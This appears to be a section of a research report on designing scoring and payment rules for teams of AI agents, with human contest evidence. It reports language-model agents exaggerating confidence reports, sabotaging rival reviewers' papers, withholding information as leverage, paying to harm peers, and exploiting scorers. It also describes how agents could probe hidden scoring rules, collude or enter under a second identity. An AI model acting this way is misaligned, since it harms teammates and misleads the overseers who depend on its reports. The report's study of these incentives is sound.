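An older rule, which Zhou and colleagues credit to Boutilier (2011), keeps only the cancelled benefit and the Brier score. It also makes honesty the best choice if agents calculate exactly, but the pivot terms matter when agents make errors. In the example, the penalty for the false report is only 0.01 under the older rule, which an agent could easily overlook, and 0.11 under the pivot mechanism. In a simulation, small random errors in the agents' payoff estimates changed the selection in 18.6% of cases under the older rule and 11.2% under the pivot mechanism.

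Language models that could look up their payoffs gave a more mixed result:

| Rule | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same winners, in the same order, as under honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy penalty only | 75.3% | 0% |
| Older rule | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot mechanism | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules almost eliminated exaggeration across the cutoff, and the simpler one reproduced the honest ranking more often. Agents in ordinary use may do worse, because they would have to work out the payoffs themselves.

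### Why a difference reward fails here

Zhou and colleagues also compared the mechanism with a difference reward. For this they used a program that picked the most profitable report for each agent, so the results show what each rule rewards and say nothing about how language models behave. Six specialists diagnosed 50 database faults, and two of them won places in each case:

| Payment rule | Average distance between report and belief | Successful diagnoses | Same selection as under honest reports |
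|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit for winning only | 0.69 | 50% | 22% |
| Benefit and inaccuracy penalty | 0.34 | 63% | 0% |
| Difference reward | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| Pivot mechanism without the Brier score | 0.53 | 88% | 75% |
| Full pivot mechanism | 0 | 91% | 100% |

A difference reward of this kind may remove the agent from the winning group and leave its place empty. In that case, the agent with a belief of 0.50 that pushes out a rival with 0.60 earns 0.50 for making the selection worse, because the place is worth 0.50 with the agent in it and nothing when empty. The earlier guarantee for difference rewards required a subtracted term that the agent can't influence. That condition fails here because the agent's own report determines who else is in the group. The pivot charge avoids the problem by filling the empty place with the best remaining candidate.

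The diagnoses were damaged less than the reports. A designer who cares only about the result and never uses the confidence figures for anything else might accept 83%.

### Limits of the mechanism

Rare audits take little work but make payments erratic. When the platform audited one report in ten, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full auditing in the web task and 30 times as high in the database task. The platform audited nobody in just over half of the rounds. The average incentive stays the same, but the proof assumes that agents care only about their average payment.

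The platform can cancel only the benefits it knows about. If a place also brings reputation or future work worth 0.05, an agent in the one-place example gains by displacing a rival whose chance of success is almost 0.05 higher than its own. Near a cutoff, even small errors of this kind can change which agents are selected. When the true benefit differed from the platform's estimate by 5%, the selection matched the honest selection in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% under the older rule.

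The mechanism doesn't prevent collusion either. Suppose one agent believes 0.70 and its only rival believes 0.60. If the rival agrees to report 0.10, the winner's charge falls from 0.60 to 0.10. When η is 1, the rival loses 0.25 of its expected Brier score, so the pair gains 0.25 overall. An operator that runs both agents could do this without an agreement.

Zhou and colleagues also hold the work fixed and assume that an audit can classify it as good or bad. That is reasonable for a retrieved document. But to check a contribution score, the audit would have to establish how much an agent added to a joint result, which is what the platform was trying to measure.

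### Helping when the share of credit is too small

The confidence experiments at least roughly fit the assumption that agents pursue their own payoff. Malenfant (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* by changing how much credit an agent gets for helping.

The agent can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or pay a cost k to uncover a hidden hazard in a teammate's case. Scripted partners guarantee that the team succeeds if the agent helps and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the agent receives a share α of it. Helping therefore pays the agent when

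α > 0.35 + k.

When helping costs 0.10, the agent benefits from helping only if its share is above 0.45. With a share of 0.30, it ends up with 0.20 if it helps instead of 0.35, even though the team gains far more than the help costs.

Malenfant tried nine costs and many different shares, with 3,015 decisions per model. At each cost, the model's switching point is the share at which it helps half the time. Three models switched close to the predicted share:

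| Model | Average error of the switching point | Helps when it would lose 0.05 | Helps when it breaks even | Helps when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of all the decisions in which helping meant a loss, but in only 15% of those just below the boundary. It must therefore have helped more often when the loss was larger, which is hard to explain as self-interest with a few mistakes.

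Two other models had no switching point, because they helped more than half the time at every share. Muse Spark 1.1 helped 23 percentage points more often when its share was high. Claude Fable 5 hardly responded to its share and helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which it would lose by helping. Both models, like Claude Opus 4.8, correctly identified the more profitable action every time Malenfant asked, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their choices. In some of their explanations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged the loss but prioritized keeping the teammate from an unsafe choice. The hazard may have influenced these choices, and the same models might help less often with ordinary requests, such as a question about code.

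Self-interest thus describes some models in this test well and others poorly. A rule designed for selfish agents is still the safer choice, because an operator can replace a generous model with a selfish one at any time. But in a mixed team, such a rule can give an agent that helps at a loss to itself a lower score than a teammate that doesn't help. If the platform keeps the highest scorers, it will gradually remove the agents that help.

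### Harming teammates for little or no gain

In several experiments, agents harmed teammates even when they gained nothing by it. The theory predicts that self-interested agents will not do this, because they have no reason to.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, simulated a scientific conference in which 50 language-model agents wrote papers and reviewed each other's. A reviewer could score a rival's paper honestly or mark it down by two levels. Each dishonest review carried a 1% chance of a two-round ban on submitting papers. The agents' goal was to get papers accepted, and they were told that the papers they reviewed competed with their own.

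Sabotage slightly raised a reviewer's own prospects. If a saboteur gets a paper rejected, the free place goes to one of the other rejected papers, and the saboteur can't choose which. With 100 candidates for the place, two of them its own, the saboteur gains 0.02 acceptances on average. In a five-agent ring, a member that counts all the members' papers as its own would gain 0.10. Ring members could also give each other top scores.

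The table shows how often reviewers took an opportunity for sabotage when each author had a fixed submission limit:

| Reviewer | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a ring | 12% | 13% |
| In a ring, counting the whole ring's papers | 75% | 30% |
| In a ring, counting only its own papers | 39% | 26% |

The second row fits the theory, since ring members had five times as much to gain, but the third row doesn't. Ring members there had the same goal as reviewers outside the rings, yet DeepSeek's ring members sabotaged rivals more than three times as often. A program that maximised its own acceptances showed no such effect, with sabotage rates of 14% inside a ring and 17% outside. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards one's own group, which other researchers have also found in language models.

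The models also underreacted to a stronger incentive to sabotage rivals. Under another rule, an author's future submission limit depended on its past scores, so a low score could restrict a rival's submissions for several rounds. In larger simulated conferences, this rule raised the payoff-maximising program's sabotage rate from 10% to 61%. In conferences without rings, DeepSeek's rate rose only from 12% to 20%, and Qwen's fell from 14% to 10%.

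Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put much heavier pressure on their agents in *The Hunger Game Debate*, telling four models that a debate was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A language model then rated how often the debaters boasted, used inflammatory language, attacked each other or flattered the judge. On persuasive essays, the combined rating rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18, and the factual accuracy score fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On search questions with a definite answer, the rating rose only from 0.07 to 0.19, and the share of correct answers fell from 24% to 20%.

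These agents were following an instruction to win, and Ma and colleagues' results don't establish that attacking a rival helped any of them win. The experiment is better evidence of how a threat affects the quality of work than of the agents' strategic skill.

Telling agents to cooperate doesn't always make them help each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which ten copies of a model each needed pieces of information that the others held, and they instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Agents could request and send pieces for free, and the sender kept its own copy. An agent could not raise its own score or anyone else's by withholding a piece.

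To find out why some groups did badly, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of what perfect play would achieve:

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
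| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The first three models completed nearly all the tasks when a program sent the replies, so they were capable of the rest of the work. They did badly when they had to answer the requests themselves, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information.

The evidence of deliberate withholding is strongest for o3. It planned to hold information back or use it as leverage in 39% of its private notes, and it described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote such notes. The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which sent about 95 pieces of information for every 100 requests in the ordinary game. Automating the requests cut its output from 50% to 17%, and a habit of withholding wouldn't explain this drop. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed it.

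A bonus for each piece shared, equal to a tenth of a task's value, almost tripled o3's output, to about half of what perfect play would achieve. This is consistent with an agent that responds more to its own payoff than to its instructions. It also suggests that a bonus can be smaller than the full value of the help and still encourage it, at least when helping doesn't reduce the helper's own payoff.

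o3's bargaining was pointless in this game, but it would make sense under leave-one-out scoring, which rewarded the Planner for hiding information and penalised it for teaching.

An agent may even pay to make a peer worse off. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, gave models a choice between four pairs of payoffs:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for its peer |
|---|---|---|
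| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

The instructions described a 100-point evaluation. After a first choice, the researchers told the model whether it was ahead of or behind its peer, then showed it a choice that the peer had supposedly made. The setting encouraged comparison, although harming the peer never earned the model any points.

After seeing an aggressive move by its peer, a Qwen3 model switched from A to C, which lowered its own score by four points and its peer's by eight. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe this as a preference for relative position. But B would have given the model the same two-point lead and three more points than C, so that preference can't fully explain the choice. It looks more like retaliation or a mistake.

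Most of the other evidence in *neuralFOMO* is harder to interpret. Mistral Small, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all kept choosing B, but the paper classifies Mistral Small as cooperative and the other two as maximising their relative advantage, based largely on the different reasons the models gave. The peer was also imaginary, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

No agent in these experiments could register a second identity or damage a team that a scorer would later compare it with. The experiments show that language models will exaggerate, withhold and sabotage when the option is obvious. The proofs about splitting identities and weakening comparison teams concern less obvious options, which an agent would first have to think of.

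### Hiding the scores

If agents game a rule because they know it, a designer might try to hide it from them. Ebrahimi and colleagues try a partial version of this by hiding the judge's scores.

A score that affects anything is hard to hide completely from the agents. In one arrangement, the agents form a chain in order of credibility, and each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. An agent at either end has only one neighbour, so it could work out that its credibility is either the highest or the lowest in the team. Pay, selection and influence over the final answer give similar clues.

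An agent could use those clues to test its guesses about the rule, such as whether long messages help it stay on the team. If long messages raise its chance of staying from 40% to 80%, the agent would usually notice after about 20 tasks with long messages and 20 with short ones. If they raise it only to 50%, the agent would need about 385 of each. (These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a standard statistical test.) Secrecy therefore makes small advantages hard to detect during a short assignment, but it does little to hide them from an operator that can pool the records of thousands of agents. Models can also learn to exploit a scoring rule during training, without deliberately testing it. The models that Cheng and colleagues trained learned to exploit a step scorer from its rewards alone.

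Hiding the payoff rule also weakens the incentives that work. The inaccuracy penalty restrained the agents in Zhou and colleagues' experiment because they knew about it, and the sharing bonus changed o3's behaviour for the same reason. An agent that doesn't know it will get credit for helping may reasonably assume it will get none.

The evidence on hiding teammates' results is mixed. Yadav and colleagues removed the public list of revenues from their game, along with system messages and the agents' own earlier notes. Output rose by 49% for GPT-5-mini and 22% for o3, but fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4. Because the experiment removed all three kinds of information at once, it isn't clear which mattered.

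Public feedback can also reduce rivalry. When Ma and colleagues added a judge that publicly scored each answer on its merits after every round, the rating for hostile and boastful behaviour on the essays fell from 1.18 to 0.71. A judge that favoured particular debaters produced more flattery. With the fair judge, however, the share of correct answers on the search questions fell from 20% to 10%, possibly because the debaters settled on an answer too early.

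### Keeping only the audits unpredictable

With random audits, a designer can publish the whole rule and keep secret only which reports the platform will check. In Zhou and colleagues' mechanism, the platform draws the audits after the reports are in, so no one knows beforehand which will be checked. If each draw is independent, an agent can't predict it from past feedback.

Audits still deter agents only if they are frequent enough or their consequences are large enough. Zhou and colleagues divide the consequences by the audit probability, which keeps the average incentive constant. The punishment in the simulated conference was fixed, so its deterrent effect depended on the audit rate.

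Suppose a reviewer normally gets 0.3 papers accepted per round. A two-round ban would deprive it of 0.6 acceptances, so a 1% chance of a ban is an expected loss of 0.006. If one act of sabotage in five succeeds, the lone reviewer with two rejected papers out of 100 has an expected gain of 0.02 / 5 = 0.004, which is less than the expected loss. A member of a five-agent ring has an expected gain of 0.10 / 5 = 0.02, and the audit rate would have to exceed 3.3% to deter it.

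A platform that sets its audit rate this way has to know which agents are working together, and it relies on them weighing costs and benefits in the way the calculation is set up. DeepSeek's ring members took 39% of their opportunities to sabotage rivals even when they counted only their own papers, so an audit rate that would deter an agent that maximises its payoff might not deter them.

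## Observed behaviour of people scored individually

Some language models harmed their teammates even when they gained nothing by it. People do this too, and economists have measured it mostly where pay depends on rank.

The economist Edward Lazear modelled pay by rank in 1989. The best performer wins a prize, and everyone else gets a smaller one. A worker can improve their chances by working harder or by damaging a rival's output, and both have a cost. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the research, gives the condition for how far a self-interested worker goes. The worker adds sabotage until

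(rise in the chance of winning from one more unit) × (gap between the prizes) = cost of that unit.

A wider gap therefore produces more sabotage, so Lazear proposed narrowing it. But a narrower gap also gives people less reason to work. Unlike the Planner's hidden build instructions, this kind of sabotage lowers the team's result.

### Sabotage in the laboratory

People who sabotage colleagues hide it, so the most exact measurements come from experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put 336 students into groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. One student acted as the employer and chose the prizes. The other three were workers, who then each chose an effort level e and a sabotage level s. A worker's output was their effort, minus the sabotage by both rivals, plus a random number between −60 and 60. Effort cost the worker e²/70 and sabotage cost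 s²/20, in a currency worth half a cent per unit.

One unit of effort adds 1 to the worker's own output, and one unit of sabotage takes 1 from each rival, so either puts the worker one unit further ahead of both rivals. When all three workers behave alike, that raises the chance of winning by 1/120. If the gap between the prizes is Δ, a worker who cares only about money chooses effort so that Δ/120 = 2e/70 and sabotage so that Δ/120 = 2s/20, which gives e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12. With equal prizes, both should be zero.

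The table compares these predictions with what the students did. The observed figures are increases relative to rounds with equal prizes, adjusted for total pay and the version of the experiment.

| Gap between prizes | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Sabotage, predicted | Sabotage, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 |
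| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 |

Sabotage rises with the gap, as Lazear expected, but about half as fast as the model predicts. The smallest gap produced more than half as much extra sabotage as the largest. Cutting the gap from 192 to 48 would therefore reduce sabotage by only 3.8 units per worker, but effort by 13.8. Narrowing the gap seems to reduce sabotage less than the theory suggests, unless the employer removes the gap altogether.

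In the basic version of the experiment, students sabotaged each other even when all three workers got the same pay, averaging 5.7 units of sabotage. When they competed for a prize, the average rose to 11.0. Competition also raised average effort from 24.9 to 37.9, but average output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0 because each unit of sabotage reduces two people's output.

I would be cautious about one part of this, a careful reader might object, because the employers chose the gaps.

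An employer may have offered a wide pay gap to a group that was already behaving badly. The groups met 30 times, so some of the sabotage may have been revenge between members. The sabotage under equal pay can't have been an attempt to win, so spite, boredom or resentment of the employer must explain at least some of it.

In the basic version, the instructions called the two choices "A" and "B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch described the setting as a workplace and used the word "sabotage", average sabotage under equal pay fell from 5.7 to 2.3. Under competition it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that is not statistically significant. This wording seems to have discouraged sabotage mostly where participants gained nothing from it. Merely instructing software agents not to undermine each other may likewise work mostly where they gain nothing from doing so.

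Letting all four people exchange public messages had a larger effect. Average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, and average output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. This was partly because the groups agreed on different pay, with employers offering equal prizes in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% without messages. But sabotage also fell in the rounds with a prize, from 11.0 to 8.2. The improvements in effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when nobody had any future cooperation to protect.

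### Sabotage outside the laboratory

There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a survey of Australian employees by Drago and Garvey (1998), who found that people helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Workers reported how willing their colleagues were to help, so the answers may partly reflect how much they liked those colleagues. In an engineer's account of Microsoft under an employee ranking system, people withheld information so that colleagues would not get ahead of them. This closely resembles the Planner's trick, but it is one person's account.

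Sport provides better records. Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two points to three in the 1990s, while a draw still earned one. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta found that teams then fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders, and committed more fouls. They compared the league with another competition in which the same teams played for unchanged rewards, which helps rule out a general change in style. The fouls are reasonable evidence of sabotage, but the extra defenders are much weaker evidence because preventing goals is a normal part of play.

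Sabotage also depends on who is ahead. In judo championships, lower-ranked fighters received more penalties for obstructing their opponents, and higher-ranked fighters were obstructed more often. Gürtler and colleagues (2013) reproduced this in a laboratory contest between three people. Those who led before the final round were sabotaged more, and expecting this made people work less in the early rounds. If a platform publishes contribution scores during a long project, a strong agent could have the same reason to work less early on.

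Making scores more equal can lead competitors to interfere with each other more. In British handicap races, the better horses carry extra weight so that the field finishes closer together. Brown and Chowdhury (2014) found that jockeys interfered with other horses more often in these races. When horses are evenly matched, a small amount of interference is more likely to change the winner, just as a small exaggeration is enough to move an agent across a nearby cutoff.

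Ranking people can lead them to sabotage each other even when no prize is attached. Charness and colleagues (2014) paid people a fixed wage and told some of them how they ranked. Knowing their rank made them work harder. But when they could also pay to impair each other's performance, some did, and effort fell well below the level that the ranking had produced.

Sabotage is easier in contests where participants grade each other, because a saboteur only has to enter a low score. In an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2010), people under-reported their rivals' output, and expecting unfair grades discouraged everyone from working. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, looked for the same behaviour in 38 million ratings that about 75,000 people gave in 511 real contests over ten years. They estimate that strategic ratings may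 have influenced the outcome of up to 12% of all contests and 25% of close ones. Less able contestants relied mainly on self-promotion rather than sabotage.

These are upper estimates, and nobody can directly observe whether a low rating is dishonest. Still, the study covers far more people than any laboratory experiment, and its setting resembles a team of software agents that review each other's work. An evaluator that asks agents to rate their teammates should at least not use those ratings to decide who keeps a place.

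### The basketball shot that players avoided

A rule change in the National Basketball Association (NBA) gives unusually clear evidence of how people respond to an individual score. When a quarter is about to end and a player has the ball far from the basket, the player can still throw it at the hoop, a shot called a heave. According to the sports site DNVR, players have scored on 239 of the 6,413 heaves (3.7%) taken from beyond the halfway line since the 2013–14 season. At three points each, a heave is worth about 0.11 points to the team on average, and a miss with no time left does the team almost no harm.

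Missing such a shot used to lower the player's shooting percentage. Someone who has made 160 of 400 three-point shots has a percentage of 40.0, and one more miss reduces it to 39.9. CBS Sports notes that some contracts reward players for their shooting percentages, so even a tenth of a percentage point could decide a bonus.

Many players avoided the shot. Some appeared to try but released the ball a fraction of a second after the buzzer, when a miss no longer counted. James Jones, the league's head of basketball operations, described "an unspoken understanding" about what they were doing.

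In September 2025 the league's board of governors approved a new rule, as reported in Local 10's *NBA's 'heave rule' will allow deep end-of-quarter shots* (2025). From the 2025–26 season, a miss counts against the team's statistics and not the player's if the player

- shoots from at least 36 feet away,
- does so in the last three seconds of one of the first three quarters, and
- is finishing a play that began in the team's own half.

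Using records of every play since 2015–16, James Kemper and Noah Liptack found that players took the heave on 58% of opportunities before the new rule and 94% after it. Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637* (2026) reproduces their summary.

Publicity could explain some of this, since the league had announced that it wanted more heaves, and at least one coach showed his players figures from a trial in the NBA's development league, where heaves had risen by 44%. But publicity doesn't explain why, before the change, the reluctance was concentrated among accurate shooters and players in the last year of a contract, who had the most to lose from a lower percentage. The new rule also had its smallest effect on inaccurate shooters, who had less to lose, although many of them were probably taking the shot already and had less room to change.

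Kemper and Liptack also used the fourth quarter, which the rule doesn't cover, as a comparison. This helps rule out a general shift in playing style that season. The comparison is imperfect because a shot at the end of the fourth quarter can decide the game.

The number of heaves also rose. Players attempted 294 by the end of November 2025, up from 151 in the same part of the previous season, according to figures the NBA gave to DNVR. That is a 95% increase, while the share of opportunities taken rose by 62%. Some of the difference may be due to chance or to how the terms are defined. Players may also be creating more opportunities, and one coach complained that they now take illegal extra steps to get the shot away.

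Players passed up 42% of their chances to help the team, even though each miss lowered their percentage by only about a tenth of a point. A software agent scored on its success rate would have a similar reason to turn down a teammate's hardest problems. The equivalent remedy is to leave failed attempts at such problems out of the agent's record.

The NBA could write a narrow exemption because distance and time are easy to measure, but players could still exploit its cutoff. A successful heave still counts, so the shot can now only improve a player's percentage. A player 34 feet from the basket with two seconds left has a reason to step back to 36 feet, where the shot is harder but a miss doesn't count. With software agents, the cutoff would be less clear, and an agent could try to have its ordinary failures classed as risky attempts.

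Another objection to the rule, from the basketball writer Zach Lowe, is that the old statistics showed which players put the team first. Stephen Curry, for example, has taken 123 shots from beyond the halfway line since 2013–14, and his career three-point percentage would be about half a percentage point higher without the misses. Once helping the team no longer hurts a player's statistics, they can't be used to tell generous players from selfish ones. The extra heaves seem worth that loss of information, but a platform that wants to know which agents would help even when it lowers their own scores has to find out another way.

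### Credit for the last contact

In online advertising, many shops pay a commission to whichever website last contacted a buyer before the sale. This rule is easy to run because the shop needs only one record per sale, but it also rewards websites for contacting buyers late.

Suppose a reviewer's article persuades ten people to buy a camera. A coupon site then appears at the checkout, and its discount persuades one more of the reviewer's readers, who would otherwise have given up. Without the article, the coupon site would have sold no cameras. If all 11 buyers click on the coupon, the rules divide the 11 sales like this:

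| Rule | Reviewer | Coupon site |
|---|---|---|
| Last contact | 0 | 11 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 1 |
| Shapley | 10.5 | 0.5 |

These invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Under the last-contact rule, the coupon site gets ten commissions for sales that would have happened anyway. The reviewer earns nothing and may stop writing, which would leave both worse off.

Shapley-based payment removes most of the reward for late arrival, but the shop has to know how many cameras each combination of websites would sell. It could hide the coupon from a random half of the reviewer's readers and compare sales between the two groups. With many websites there are too many combinations to test, so the shop has to rely on estimates or on what the websites report. Misreported sales can raise a Shapley value too, as the advertising example from Basteck and Huettner showed.

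If a judge gives most of the credit to the final message, a software agent that submits the finished program is in the same position as the coupon site. It can get more credit just by sending the last message, without doing better work.

### Contestants that can copy themselves

The last-contact rule does have one advantage, which is that the coupon site gains little by using a second name. Each sale has only one last contact, so a second name helps only if it makes the site the last contact more often.

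Pay by rank is much more exposed to an agent entering twice. In the laboratory contest with the widest gap between prizes and the lower total pay, the winner got 228 and each loser got 36, so each of three equal contestants could expect 100 on average. If one of them could enter twice and the employer kept the same prizes, the four entries would compete for a total of 336, and that contestant could expect half of it, or 168. If the employer instead kept the total at 300, the contestant could expect 150. That is 1.5 times the pay from a single entry, the same gain that an agent in a team of three gets under equal division.

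A student would have had to do the work twice to collect this, but an operator can start a second copy of a software agent and pay only for the computing. The calculation assumes that the two entries succeed or fail independently, though copies of one model often make the same mistakes. If their outputs were always identical, a second entry would not improve the chance of first place, but with fixed prizes the operator would still collect another 36 for the losing entry.

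Sabotage may also be easier for software. In the laboratory model, predicted sabotage is inversely proportional to its cost, so if it cost a tenth as much, a self-interested worker would choose ten times as much of it, up to any limit in the setting. A wider gap affected the students much less than the model predicted, and it might also affect a language model less than predicted, or more. In the experiments with language models, the models showed both restraint and pointless aggression, often in ways one would not predict from a person's motives.

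Some of the students' restraint clearly depended on expecting to meet the same people again, since the benefit of talking vanished in the final round. An agent that can return under a new name lacks this reason for restraint. To get the same restraint from software, a platform would have to attach each agent's record to its operator, so that the record survives a change of name.
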